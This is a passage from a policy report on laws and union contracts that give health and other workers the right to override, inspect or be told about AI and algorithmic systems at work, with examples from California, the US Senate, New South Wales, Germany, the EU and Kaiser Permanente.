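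The signed text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) requires hospitals and clinics to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed staff can still exercise independent judgement when AI informs a patient's care. The law also bars hospitals and clinics from using AI alone to perform a clinical function that legally requires a licence. It sets no start date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027.

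Lawmakers weakened the bill. In April it would have required hospitals to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on a system's output, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). By July it required only reasonable steps to protect the clinician's ability to judge, according to a later analysis by the board. The April wording might have prevented more thoughtless approvals, though hospitals would have struggled to prove what a clinician was thinking.

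Adam Hart would have had a good argument under AB 1979 if his hospital had been in California, because a protocol that requires fluid after every sepsis alert leaves little room for judgement. But licensing boards handle most of the enforcement, and the law does not ban retaliation.

Newsom vetoed a companion bill, AB 2575, the same day. According to GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), the bill would have barred an employer from punishing a worker in direct patient care "based solely on" the worker's decision to override or rely on an AI system. The word "solely" would have left employers some room to claim another motive. They could still have punished a worker for breaking an ordinary procedure, but not for breaking one that required staff to defer to the AI system.

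The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026) objected that providers use AI to assist with care, not to make decisions. The software may only assist, but the rules around it can still make its output decisive, as they did in Hart's case. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) points out that, after the veto, the state protects a clinician's judgement but does not specifically protect a clinician who disagrees with an algorithm.

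### The federal bill

The *Right to Override Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Senate, would require health employers to let clinicians override an AI output "in a timely manner" when they judge this appropriate for the patient. Employers could not punish them for doing so, including through bad performance reviews or worse schedules, and would face fines of up to $76,987 per violation and ten times that for repeat violations. The bill would also cover people who decide whether a health insurer will pay for treatment.

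The bill would create an AI committee at each employer, with at least as many non-managers as managers and a seat for any union. The employer would have to review the committee's findings, including complaints about outputs that staff often override. But the committee could only advise, so frontline workers still could not suspend a system.

Senators introduced the bill in October 2025, and LegiScan's *Right to Override Act* (2025) lists no later action. The bill will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both houses pass it first.

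| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who can set an output aside | Is that person protected from punishment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Oversight rules due from December 2027 | Whoever the employer appoints | Not expressly |
| SB 947 | Starts July 2027 | A reviewer, probably a manager | Not clearly |
| AB 1979 | Should start January 2027 | Licensed clinicians | Not by this law |
| AB 2575 | Vetoed | Workers giving direct patient care | Yes, if the override was the only reason |
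| Right to Override Act | Pending | Health professionals | Yes |

### Why workers with authority don't use it

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a score to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Counsellors could change the result, but they questioned fewer than one decision in 100, according to Kuziemski and Misuraca's *AI governance in the public sector* (2020). The explanations included a lack of time, worry about how supervisors would react, and a belief that the software was objective. The system scored answers to a questionnaire and was not AI in the modern sense, but a caseworker with a modern tool and a long queue would face the same pressures.

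Paperwork can also discourage workers from overriding a system. If a nurse can accept an alert with one click but has to spend two minutes writing an explanation to override it, overriding 15 alerts in a shift takes her half an hour. Others can learn from a written reason, so it is probably better to shorten the explanation than to remove it. Allegheny County's call workers faced a similar hurdle because they needed a supervisor's approval to reject a "mandatory" label.

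Performance targets can discourage overrides even more effectively. The health news site STAT (2023) investigated naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth that used software to predict how long older patients would need to stay in rehabilitation. Managers set staff a target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the predictions, and employees who strayed from the predictions risked discipline or dismissal. UnitedHealth denied that the tool made coverage decisions. That could be formally correct, because employees were involved, but a person who may lose their job for departing from a prediction has very little authority over it. The Right to Override Act would cover staff like these.

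Workers also have to consider what happens if they are wrong. Liz Ortega, who wrote AB 2575, told Capitol Weekly that health workers are in "a double bind", blamed if they follow a bad output and at risk of retaliation if they override it. Madeleine Elish, who studied accidents involving automated systems, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). Like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator takes the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it.

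If an AI system harmed a patient, AB 2575 would also have barred its developer or the hospital from escaping liability by arguing that a clinician's failure to override the system was the real cause. They could still have argued that the clinician shared the fault.

Employers would be wrong to excuse every override, however. In the external evaluation of Epic's sepsis model, 88 per cent of alerts were false. A nurse who dismissed 100 such alerts without looking at the patients would be right about 88 times, and probably nobody would notice, but she would have ignored about 12 people with sepsis. A fair employer would ask whether she checked the patient and had a sensible reason, and would judge her in roughly the same way when she follows the software.

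### Can oversight rules excuse bad systems?

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, argues that oversight rules can do harm even when employers obey them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 such policies. The policies assume that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, but experiments on automation bias suggest that people often can't. An ineffective reviewer leaves the mistakes in place while making the system look safe enough to adopt. When the system fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer.

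Under SB 947, an employer breaks the law if it dismisses someone solely because of a score. If the employer relies primarily on the score and a manager spends 30 seconds confirming it, the dismissal may be lawful, even though the worker is no better off.

Green would require the agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then get to review both before the agency could adopt the system.

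People do sometimes catch mistakes, as the Allegheny call workers did. Their case shows that oversight can work when workers have independent evidence, but not that it works elsewhere, so it supports Green's demand for testing. Defenders of the EU's approach can also reply that Article 14 is only one of the Act's requirements. Developers of high-risk systems must also meet standards for data, accuracy and risk management, so a human overseer is not supposed to make up for a bad system.

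Crootof, Kaminski and Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), argue that people in these systems do more than correct errors. They may also slow a decision down, treat someone with dignity or take responsibility. A benefits caseworker who listens to a claimant could be worth having even if she never improves the software's accuracy. Crootof and colleagues also criticise laws that add a human without deciding that person's role, so they agree with Green about much of the problem.

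Green seems right about laws that only require a reviewer to be present. The argument counts less against giving nurses and caseworkers real power to override, because it concerns whether people can make a bad system safe, not whether they should have to follow one. Hart's patient was better off with a nurse who could object, but the hospital still needed a better protocol.

### What overrides can reveal

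An employer that records overrides can look for faults that no single worker would notice, but an override only shows that someone disagreed. In *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2018), Nanji and colleagues examined three years of drug-safety alerts at a large teaching hospital. Prescribers overrode 73 per cent of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. Across all the types of alert studied, about 60 per cent of overrides were appropriate.

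Overrides were appropriate about 98 per cent of the time for duplicate-drug alerts, but only 2 per cent of the time for alerts suggesting a change because of a patient's kidney function. A hospital that switched off whatever its staff overrode would have removed some useless alerts and some that patients badly needed. These were conventional alerts rather than AI, but the same caution should apply to AI.

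The overall override rate can also hide a fault. Suppose a hospital's sepsis software produces 1,000 alerts a month, each with a fluid order, and 50 of them are for dialysis patients. Nurses override the order in 45 of those 50 alerts and in 285 of the other 950. The rate is 90 per cent for dialysis patients and 30 per cent for everyone else, but the overall rate is only 33 per cent. Finding the problem requires comparing the two groups, so the hospital needs a record of which patients were on dialysis.

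| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The output, the time and the software version | Shows whether overrides rose after an update |
| The information the system used | Helps to separate bad data from a bad model |
| What the worker did instead, and a brief reason | Separates a fault from a preference or a slip |
| Relevant facts about the case | Reveals problems confined to one group |
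| What happened afterwards | Helps reviewers judge who was right |
| Outputs that staff accepted | Gives a total to compare with, and a sample to check for missed errors |

Even a good record can't always show whether the worker or the software was right. If a nurse withholds fluid and the patient recovers, nobody knows what the fluid would have done. When a call worker decides not to investigate a family, the county may never find out whether a child was in danger. Reviewers therefore have to examine a sample of cases themselves, including some where the worker agreed with the software.

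A low override rate is just as hard to interpret. The Polish figure could mean that the scores were nearly always right, but the counsellors' reported worries suggest otherwise. A rate can also rise because managers have stopped punishing people for overriding, even if the software hasn't changed.

For that reason, it matters who sees the records. If managers use them to rank staff, workers may follow bad outputs or give whatever reason causes the least trouble. The Right to Override Act would generally prohibit sharing override data about an identifiable professional, with exceptions for malpractice cases and for telling patients about their care. Employers could still review how well the software performs. On a small night shift, even grouped figures could identify someone, so a hospital might have to combine data from several months or wards.

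The EU's AI Act will require deployers to keep the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically, usually for at least six months. The Act does not expressly require every such system to log whether a worker overrode it, so an employer could keep all the required logs and still have no record of overrides.

Somebody also has to act on the pattern of overrides. A hospital could agree in advance to review a system when overrides in any group of patients pass a certain rate, and to suspend it if the review finds a serious fault. Enough well-founded overrides could then lead the hospital to switch the software off, without any nurse needing the power to do so alone.

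## Rights to be told about an AI system and to inspect it

Override records can show that nurses or caseworkers keep disagreeing with a system's outputs, but not why it produces them. Finding out why usually requires inspecting the system itself. Several laws give workers or their representatives a right to be told about AI at work, and a few let them inspect it. Many of these rights are new or not yet in force, so the evidence on them is limited to a handful of case studies and court rulings. Almost all of this evidence concerns software that manages people, rather than systems for physical safety or patient care.

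### From a suspicion to a finding

Suppose warehouse pickers notice that their targets have become harder to meet. The software used to allow 30 seconds to pick an item and 6 seconds to walk to the next one, or 100 items an hour. Then an update removed the walking time, and the target rose to 120. A picker knows only that the number on her scanner has gone up. Her manager, who may not know about the update either, tells her it's a busy month. If she could inspect the software's change history, she could find out within minutes that the update raised her target.

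| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether the employer uses a score for something its developer never intended, such as disciplining staff with a score meant for planning shifts |
| Data | Missing or wrong information, such as items a scanner failed to register |
| Settings | A target, threshold or time allowance that somebody chose and could change |
| Change history | Whether the trouble began with an update |
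| Error records | Whether somebody else has already found the same fault |

Error records could have helped the British subpostmasters. Fujitsu, which built Horizon, kept a log of known errors, but the Post Office resisted disclosing it when the subpostmasters sued. With the log, a subpostmaster facing an unexplained shortfall could have checked whether Fujitsu already knew of a bug that caused similar shortfalls.

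Workers can also mistake the effect of a rule for bad luck. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a 2020 ruling by a court in Bologna that the food delivery company Deliveroo had unlawfully penalised riders. The company's system gave riders less access to shifts if they had missed work, even because of illness or a strike. A rider who got worse shifts after a strike might have suspected a connection, but would have needed to know the rule to be sure.

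These records are most useful for software that follows rules people have written. The settings of a machine-learning model may not explain its outputs, so testing the model would be more useful. For example, someone could run the same 200 past cases through the versions from before and after an update and see which answers changed. A right to be told about a system does not normally cover this kind of testing.

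### What the New South Wales Act requires

The Australian state of New South Wales has gone further than most governments in treating software as a workplace hazard. A parliamentary committee reported in 2022 on how digital systems affect workers' mental health, according to the NSW Government. Hamilton Locke's *NSW Parliament passes WHS Digital Work System Duty* describes how Parliament rejected a Greens bill and the government dropped a similar duty from a workers' compensation bill in 2025. A separate bill passed on 12 February 2026 and became the Digital Work Systems Act when it received assent six days later.

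The Act defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". This covers a simple formula that divides up shifts as well as a sophisticated AI model. Nobody has to prove that a product is AI before the law applies, which is sensible because Robodebt's averaging would not have counted as AI.

Employers must ensure, "so far as is reasonably practicable", that their use of these systems doesn't put workers' health and safety at risk. A more specific duty covers systems that allocate work. According to the text of the NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026), the employer must consider whether the allocation creates or results in any of these risks:

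- excessive or unreasonable workloads
- excessive or unreasonable metrics for assessing and tracking performance
- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance
- unlawful discrimination.

The pickers' new target could come under the first two. But the Act doesn't define "excessive" or "unreasonable", so a union would have to show that 120 items an hour was too many. It could do so much more easily if it knew that the software no longer allows time for walking.

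The law firm Mallesons notes in *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws* that many commentators thought the employer's general safety duty already covered this. The government said it wanted to put the matter "beyond doubt". An explicit duty is still worth having if inspectors and employers no longer have to argue about whether scheduling software is a safety issue.

### How an inspection would work

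The Act gives its inspection power to entry permit holders, who are union officials with a permit from the state's Industrial Relations Commission to enter workplaces and look into suspected safety breaches. According to SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines*, they can already inspect any system relevant to a suspected breach, including a digital one. The new power lets them require the employer's "reasonable assistance" with the inspection. Officials can examine a machine by walking up to it, but they need this help with a digital system because they can learn very little about it without logging in.

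In the pickers' case, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The pickers tell their union that the pace is hurting them, and an official comes to suspect a breach of the safety law.
2. The official gives the employer at least 48 hours' notice of the visit, and no more than 14 days'.
3. At the warehouse, the official asks for help to see the parts of the system that bear on the suspected breach, such as the time allowances and recent changes to them.
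4. The employer helps, unless doing so would break another state or federal law.
5. If they disagree, either side can call in a SafeWork inspector, or the Industrial Relations Commission can deal with the dispute.

An employer that refuses without a reasonable excuse faces a fine of up to A$66,770 for a company or A$13,310 for an individual, according to Mallesons. A large retailer might well rather pay the fine than show a union how its warehouse software works, though it would also have to consider what the commission might do.

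The official must suspect that something is wrong before inspecting, so the power depends on workers noticing problems. It would be more useful against a punishing pace, which everyone on the shift can feel, than against a small bias in how the software shares out the best shifts.

The notice period also gives an employer time to restore the old target before the official arrives. An official who looked only at the current settings would then find nothing wrong, so the change history may be the most important thing to request.

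The power might not help in a case like Adam Hart's, because permit holders investigate suspected breaches that relate to or affect a worker (Greenwood, 2026, *New Digital Work Systems Laws*). Elven Mitchell's complaint would fit better, since a union could argue that checking so many false alerts gives nurses an excessive workload.

### What employers objected to

Employers objected most strongly to the inspection power. Business groups warned that union officials might get into internal emails, payroll and personnel files. Greenwood, of the employers' group Business NSW, gives the example of builders who run their whole business through one online portal. An official who came to look at rosters might also learn that an expensive concrete pour was due the next morning, or what margin the builder made on wages. Greenwood doesn't explain the danger, but a union in a dispute with the builder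 could presumably use either fact.

This worry is reasonable, but it mostly concerns how an inspection is done. A manager could operate the portal while the official watched, or export only the rosters and the settings used to produce them. Greenwood wants the guidelines to require more care than giving the official a password, and unions would lose little by agreeing.

The law firm Lander & Rogers warns that companies may use the same system in several jurisdictions with different privacy laws, and may have to change their IT and record-keeping before they can give the required help. A small firm that rents its scheduling software might not know how to find the change history.

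The Australian Institute of Health and Safety, which represents safety professionals, had a different objection. *Calls for NSW Government to Rethink New Digital Safety Laws for Workplaces* (2026) calls the bill "fundamentally flawed" because it treats technology as a unique hazard and ignores the root cause, poor work design. The institute has a point, since a supervisor can set a dangerous pace without software. But when software sets the pace, it is partly where the work is designed, so somebody has to be able to inspect it.

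Parliament changed the bill to meet some of these concerns.

| Concern | Change |
|---|---|
| The definition could cover email and messaging | Parliament removed the word "software" |
| Officials could arrive without warning | They must give at least 48 hours' notice |
| Nobody knew what "reasonable assistance" meant | SafeWork NSW must consult the public and publish guidelines before the power starts |
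| The law might have bad side effects | The minister must review it after a year |

Removing "software" from the definition probably achieved little, because most software contains algorithms. Mallesons also thinks the definition's scope is still unclear. The guidelines matter far more, because an official can use the power only in the types of workplace they cover. SafeWork NSW could therefore start with guidelines for warehouses and leave hospitals out.

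### A law that has mostly not started

Only the provisions that let SafeWork NSW prepare the guidelines took effect when the Act received assent, according to SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*. The employers' new duties and the inspection power will begin at least a month after the guidelines are published, on a date the government has not announced. In June 2026 SafeWork NSW was planning two rounds of talks with selected groups, then four to six weeks of public consultation on a draft. The guidelines do not seem to have been published by early December, and there is no sign that the inspection power has taken effect.

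The changes may never take effect, because the state's opposition parties have promised to repeal them if they win the next election, due in March 2027. Unions NSW, quoted in OHS Reps' *NSW Passes Digital Work Systems Act 2026*, called the Act a "breakthrough for hundreds of thousands of workers", but it has not yet given any of them a new power they can use.

National law could also supersede the Act. In October 2026 a review of Australia's model safety laws, which most states follow, recommended a national AI strategy covering surveillance, work allocation and work intensity. It also recommended stronger worker representation, according to the Australian Council of Trade Unions' *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026). If the model laws come to cover the same matters, the New South Wales minister must review the Act against them.

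### Consent in Germany

German works councils have a stronger and much older right. Employees elect a works council to represent them, whether or not they belong to a union. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce or use technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The courts have long read "designed to monitor" as "capable of monitoring", so the rule covers most software that records who did what and when.

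If the employer and the works council can't agree, a conciliation committee decides, with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The council therefore has no permanent veto, but the employer can't go ahead until the dispute is settled, and the council can ask a labour court to stop it if it tries. This gives the employer a reason to answer questions early. At UC Davis, Melissa Beebe's union could ask about the BioButton but not delay its introduction. A German works council probably could have delayed it, because a device that records alerts may also show how quickly each nurse responds.

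A 2021 reform requires employers to tell the council in good time about plans to use AI in working procedures. Councils could already bring in outside experts at the employer's expense, but they had to show that they needed one. The law now treats an expert as necessary whenever a council has to assess AI. The council and the employer must still agree on the expert and the cost, so an employer can still delay the process.

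The right to consent is limited to protecting employees from monitoring, so a council worried about patients has to raise its concerns through a rule about monitoring. In January 2024 a Hamburg labour court refused to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts. The employer could not see what staff did in those accounts, so there was no monitoring for the council to control. A chatbot that gives nurses bad advice could also fall outside the rule if their employer cannot see how they use it.

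Many workers also have no works council. Employees have to elect one, and fewer than half of private-sector employees in Germany have one where they work.

### What EU law adds

The EU's AI Act requires much less than German law. Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers that they "will be subject to the use" of it. This duty does not cover the system's settings, change history or error records, and it gives nobody a right to object. It is one of the rules on high-risk systems, so it should apply from December 2027 under the new timetable.

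The wording also leaves unclear who counts as affected. A picker scored by software is clearly subject to it. A nurse who receives sepsis alerts uses the system, but it assesses the patient, so her hospital might argue that it has no duty to tell her anything.

Developers must give deployers instructions that describe a high-risk system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. A works council could use these instructions to answer many of its questions, but the Act gives workers no right of their own to see them. Workers' representatives would have to ask the employer for them under national law.

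The Platform Work Directive requires much more, but only for people who work through apps. Platforms must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, what data the systems use, and which factors count most. Workers' representatives are entitled to more detail, and platforms must consult them before making important changes to the systems. If a platform has more than 250 workers in a country, it must also pay the reasonable costs of an expert to help the representatives.

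In Human Rights Watch's survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had locked them out of their account at least once. Nearly half of those, or roughly one in seven of everyone surveyed, were later cleared of wrongdoing. These findings suggest why the right to be told matters, since a worker who knows the reason for a suspension can at least say what is wrong with it.

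### Four countries out of 27

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia wrote the directive into national law by the 2 December 2026 deadline, according to a count by the news site EUobserver cited in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into effect. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli reported that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

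A directive binds governments, and workers generally can't enforce it against a private company until their country has put it into law. A courier in Berlin may therefore have to wait, even though *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that the upper house of Germany's parliament had called for a draft bill before the deadline. *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". The EU's top court can fine governments that don't, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for being late to implement the directive that protects whistleblowers.

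The European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* describes the platform directive as containing the EU's first duties on algorithmic transparency. Warehouse and hospital staff have no equivalent. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management for workplaces in general, but the request doesn't oblige the Commission to propose a law, and no such law is in force.

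| | Who can use it | What they get | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales Act | Union officials with a permit | Help to inspect a system after a suspected breach | Waiting for guidelines |
| German works council law | Elected works councils | Consent over monitoring technology, and an expert on AI | In force |
| EU AI Act | Affected workers and their representatives | Notice that the employer will use a high-risk system | Due in December 2027 |
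| Platform Work Directive | App-based workers and their representatives | Main factors behind decisions, consultation, and sometimes a paid expert | National laws in four countries |

### Whether the rights change anything

The best evidence comes from places where workers have had such rights for years. *Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services* (Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady, 2023) compares cases from Germany and Norway in which employers had brought in software to monitor and direct service staff. In both countries, worker representatives negotiated limits on how managers could use the software, using data protection law and their rights to take part in decisions.

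These cases show that representatives can change how an employer uses a system, not only learn about it. But unions are well established in both countries, and case studies can't show how often representatives succeed. The studies also weren't designed to measure injuries, so they can't show whether the limits made anyone safer. Changing how an employer monitors and controls staff, as these representatives did, is also very different from finding a hidden fault in a clinical model.

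Spain's version is less demanding. Since 2021, companies of every kind, not just delivery platforms, have had to tell their works councils about the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms that affect working conditions or decisions about who keeps a job. The council has no power of consent, so if it discovers that the pickers' walking time has disappeared, it still has to persuade the employer to put it back.

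Workers without strong representatives have mostly relied on courts and regulators. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for dismissing drivers through automated systems. A fine that large may well make other platforms more careful, but this remedy is slow, and few drivers could pursue such a case themselves.

### Trade secrets and missing expertise

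A company may refuse to explain a system because competitors could copy it. This is sometimes a fair concern, but it rarely justifies keeping everything secret. The pickers don't need the source code to learn that the software allows them no time to walk.

European courts have become less willing to let companies withhold information solely because it is secret. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Drivers for Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, used this law to ask how the companies had made decisions about them. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ordered the companies to disclose more, and did not accept that trade secrets justified their refusal.

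In February 2025 the EU's top court ruled on the case of an Austrian who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that the company that ran the check had to explain, in terms the customer could understand, how it had used the customer's data. If the company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much to pass on. The same approach could work for a union that wants to see how a warehouse sets its targets.

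German law deals with the problem by forbidding works council members and their experts to disclose business secrets that the employer has marked as confidential. An employer can therefore show them sensitive material with less risk, and has a weaker excuse for withholding it. But council members may find a serious fault and be unable to give the details to the colleagues who elected them.

Lack of expertise can be a greater obstacle than secrecy. A union official in New South Wales may get to see a model's settings and not know which of them matter, and the Act doesn't provide a specialist. An expert would also help representatives ask for something specific, such as every change to the walking allowance since January. That request might produce one useful line, whereas a request for "the algorithm" could produce 2,000 pages of code.

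Sometimes the employer doesn't have the information either. A hospital that rents its sepsis software may never have seen the developer's error records or the data behind the model, so workers with a right to inspect the hospital's systems still won't see them. The hospital could ask for regular access to these records when it negotiates the contract, because the developer will be much harder to persuade once the hospital depends on the software.

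## Union agreements on the use of AI

Even without a law, a union can negotiate rights over AI for workers, such as notice, consultation or a power to override, and write them into a contract with the employer. American employees have nothing like the German works council's power of consent, so a contract is often the strongest protection they can get. Nobody seems to have measured whether AI clauses prevent harm. The best evidence on unions and safety comes from coal mines and nursing homes and doesn't concern AI.

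### How a contract clause gains force

Suppose a hospital's contract requires 60 days' notice before it introduces AI that affects nurses' work. In March the hospital switches on a new sepsis alert without telling anyone. Under a typical US contract, the dispute would go like this:

1. The union files a grievance, which is a formal complaint that the hospital has broken the contract.
2. Union representatives and managers meet, often at several levels, to try to settle it.
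3. If they can't, the union takes the case to an arbitrator, a neutral person whom both sides accept.
4. The arbitrator decides whether the hospital broke the contract and can order a remedy, such as switching off the alert until the 60 days have passed.

A union can take a dispute to arbitration itself, whereas a worker under section 11(c) needs the government to bring the case. Courts rarely overturn an arbitrator's decision. But arbitration can take months, and in the meantime workers normally have to follow a disputed order unless it endangers them. A clause that lets a nurse set aside an AI alert is more useful at the bedside.

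An arbitrator can enforce only what the contract says. If the contract requires the union's consent, a hospital can't use an AI alert until the union agrees. If it requires only consultation, the hospital can go ahead after hearing the union's objections.

Small qualifications can also weaken an agreement. A contract published by 1199SEIU, a health workers' union, requires the employer to give 120 days' notice before buying new AI, but only "when practicable". Notice before a purchase is valuable because the employer still has leverage over the developer. But an employer that buys in a hurry could argue that notice was impracticable.

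Unions win clauses on AI partly because employers want to avoid a strike. Most US contracts forbid strikes until they expire, so this pressure is greatest every few years, when the contract comes up for renewal. The software may change many times in between. US employers must bargain over pay, hours and working conditions but not over every business decision, and an employer may claim that it doesn't have to bargain over its choice of software.

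### The Kaiser agreement

Kaiser Permanente is a non-profit health insurer and hospital group with 12.9 million members and more than 240,000 employees. In August 2025 it reached an agreement on AI with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of those employees. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) calls the agreement the first comprehensive effort by a major healthcare employer and its unions to give workers a voice in every phase of AI decisions.

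The three researchers watched the negotiations, except for management's private meetings, but they were not complete outsiders. Before the talks began, Kochan had presented both sides with a plan for involving workers, and the negotiators drew on it. Kaiser and the Alliance could also suggest changes to a draft of the report. The account is unusually detailed, but other observers might have been less enthusiastic about the result.

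Seventeen representatives from each side met six times, for two or three days each. They used "interest-based bargaining", in which each side explains what it needs before arguing over specific demands. Managers wanted to adopt AI quickly. Union representatives replied that asking workers early would save time, and described tools that Kaiser had bought before asking the people who would use them.

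### What counts as early

Both sides agreed that workers should be involved early, but they disagreed about how early. The unions wanted to help decide which problem needed solving and whether AI was a good way to solve it. Some managers thought the earliest realistic point was when Kaiser began planning how to introduce a product.

The point at which Kaiser consults its nurses could decide whether it buys new software at all. Suppose it wants to reduce mistakes on its medical advice line. Nurses there say that at busy times they now get 30 seconds or less between calls, compared with about ten minutes in the past, according to The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026). If Kaiser asked them at the start, they might say they need longer breaks instead of software, but once it had chosen the software, they could discuss little except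 training and timing.

Managers objected that Kaiser's regions and departments make many technology decisions separately, and that some involve confidential information or specialist knowledge. One manager warned that a promise to involve workers "at inception" would lead to grievances, because nobody could say exactly when an idea began.

Under the final text, Kaiser will use employees' input during the life of a technology, which "may include" identifying the problem and designing the solution. This vaguer promise makes it harder for the unions to complain when they hear about a technology too late, because an arbitrator would struggle to find a breach when the text only says what input "may include".

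The unions also asked for a list of the AI tools already in use. Managers replied that compiling one might not be feasible. Few of the managers in the room chose technology themselves, so some union members wondered who did.

The two sides also disagreed over the word "override". Managers said licensed clinicians were already legally responsible for their decisions, so the law protected their judgement. But the Alliance also represents staff without licences, and its negotiators argued that these workers could have good reasons to disagree with an AI system too. The agreement does not use the word. It states that AI should complement clinical judgement and "professional practice", a phrase added for non-clinical staff, with "the ability to intervene, as appropriate", but does not specify who decides what is appropriate.

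### A task force and 3,500 teams

*AI and Technology* (2025), an agreement between Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, sets up a national task force of five union members and five managers. The task force discusses AI projects that affect at least two of Kaiser's regional markets, and can agree to look at other large projects. Kaiser shares its plans with the task force, whose members can bring in experts, discuss problems and recommend changes.

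The task force has no power to approve, delay or stop a system. The text doesn't require Kaiser to reply to its recommendations, while employers in Ontario must answer their safety committees within 21 days. Its influence will depend heavily on who sits on it. Kochan and colleagues want the management members to include the executives who decide what Kaiser buys, since they could act on a good argument without passing it on.

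The other part of the agreement relies on Kaiser's unit-based teams, which date from 2005. In each team, frontline workers, managers and often doctors from the same department discuss how to improve care and the way they work. Kaiser has more than 3,500 active teams. The agreement promises them training in innovation and a better version of the database that tracks their projects, so that good ideas can spread between regions.

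The teams' new task is mostly to find uses for AI. As written, it does not specifically include looking for faults in the systems they already use, although they may be better placed to do so than anyone else at Kaiser. If the database recorded faults as well as ideas, a team that found an alert misfiring for dialysis patients could check whether a hospital in another city had the same problem.

Someone would have to sort through the concerns the teams send. If each of the 3,500 teams raised one a year, the task force would receive about 67 a week. The negotiators considered having Kaiser's regional partnership councils do the sorting, but worried that the councils were overloaded and varied too much. They left the task force to decide who would do it.

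Most of the Kaiser agreement would be hard to take to arbitration. Kochan and colleagues concede that its statement of values doesn't create "clear, enforceable guidelines or guardrails". The agreement's firmest promise is that Kaiser will tell the union about new AI for monitoring productivity or performance. Even that notice follows "local practice", and the union can pursue a dispute only under its local contract. The promise wouldn't cover a sepsis alert that monitors patients rather than staff.

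### What has happened since

The agreement survived a bitter pay dispute that soon followed. Alliance unions struck for five days in October 2025, and the largest group of strikers, in California and Hawaii, struck again for about a month in early 2026. Kaiser abandoned national bargaining and settled with each local union separately, but both sides kept the AI agreement and attached it to every local contract.

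Holmes and Peasnall (2026) told Kaiser's staff in *Alliance union agreements ratified* that members had approved all 52 contracts by 16 April 2026. The parties had 120 days from ratification to set up the task force, so it should have existed by mid-August. In September, MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* reported that Kaiser was upgrading the project database. There seems to be no public record of any recommendation by the task force or of any AI fault that the teams have found.

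The California Nurses Association, which is not part of the Alliance, has an older but weaker right than the Alliance's. Its contract requires Kaiser to tell it about new technology. The union says Kaiser sometimes doesn't, so it asks members to report any AI they encounter. The Coalition of Kaiser Permanente Unions, a separate group, runs a similar campaign called "see something, say something". Kaiser declined to give The Markup a list of its AI systems.

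These unions have had some success without a formal veto. The nurses' union says it stopped a pilot that would have used cameras to replace the staff who sit with confused patients. In 2024 nurses petitioned against software that rated their empathy and tone of voice on calls. Kaiser's tests of the software ended that November, though union representatives heard that managers might bring it back. The petition may have helped, but Kaiser's reasons are unknown because it would not answer questions about the tool.

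### What other unions have won

Nearly 15,000 nurses at three New York hospital systems went on strike in January 2026, some of them for 41 days. Gothamist reviewed agreements from all three systems and found that each lets nurses use their clinical judgement to override AI recommendations and raise concerns about AI "without repercussions". California's governor later vetoed a bill that would have given the state's nurses similar protection. The New York clauses would fit a case like Adam Hart's because they apply even when the nurse isn't in danger.

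The contracts offer weaker protection for jobs. If AI leads a hospital to cut staff, managers must meet the union to discuss the effects. At Montefiore, one of the three systems, a union representative told 12 nurses in May 2026 that the hospital planned to eliminate their posts. They worked in utilisation review, which involves checking whether patients' treatment is necessary. According to TechSpot, one of them said the nurses had returned from the strike to find their work reorganised without explanation.

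The union said that AI was replacing the nurses. Montefiore called its claims "inaccurate and misleading" and said the software helped with paperwork and was not clinical. It did not tell Prism whether the software used AI. If the software doesn't use AI, the clause may not apply. New South Wales avoided this problem by writing its law to cover any algorithm. Even if Montefiore's software does use AI, the clause entitles the union to a meeting but doesn't guarantee the 12 jobs.

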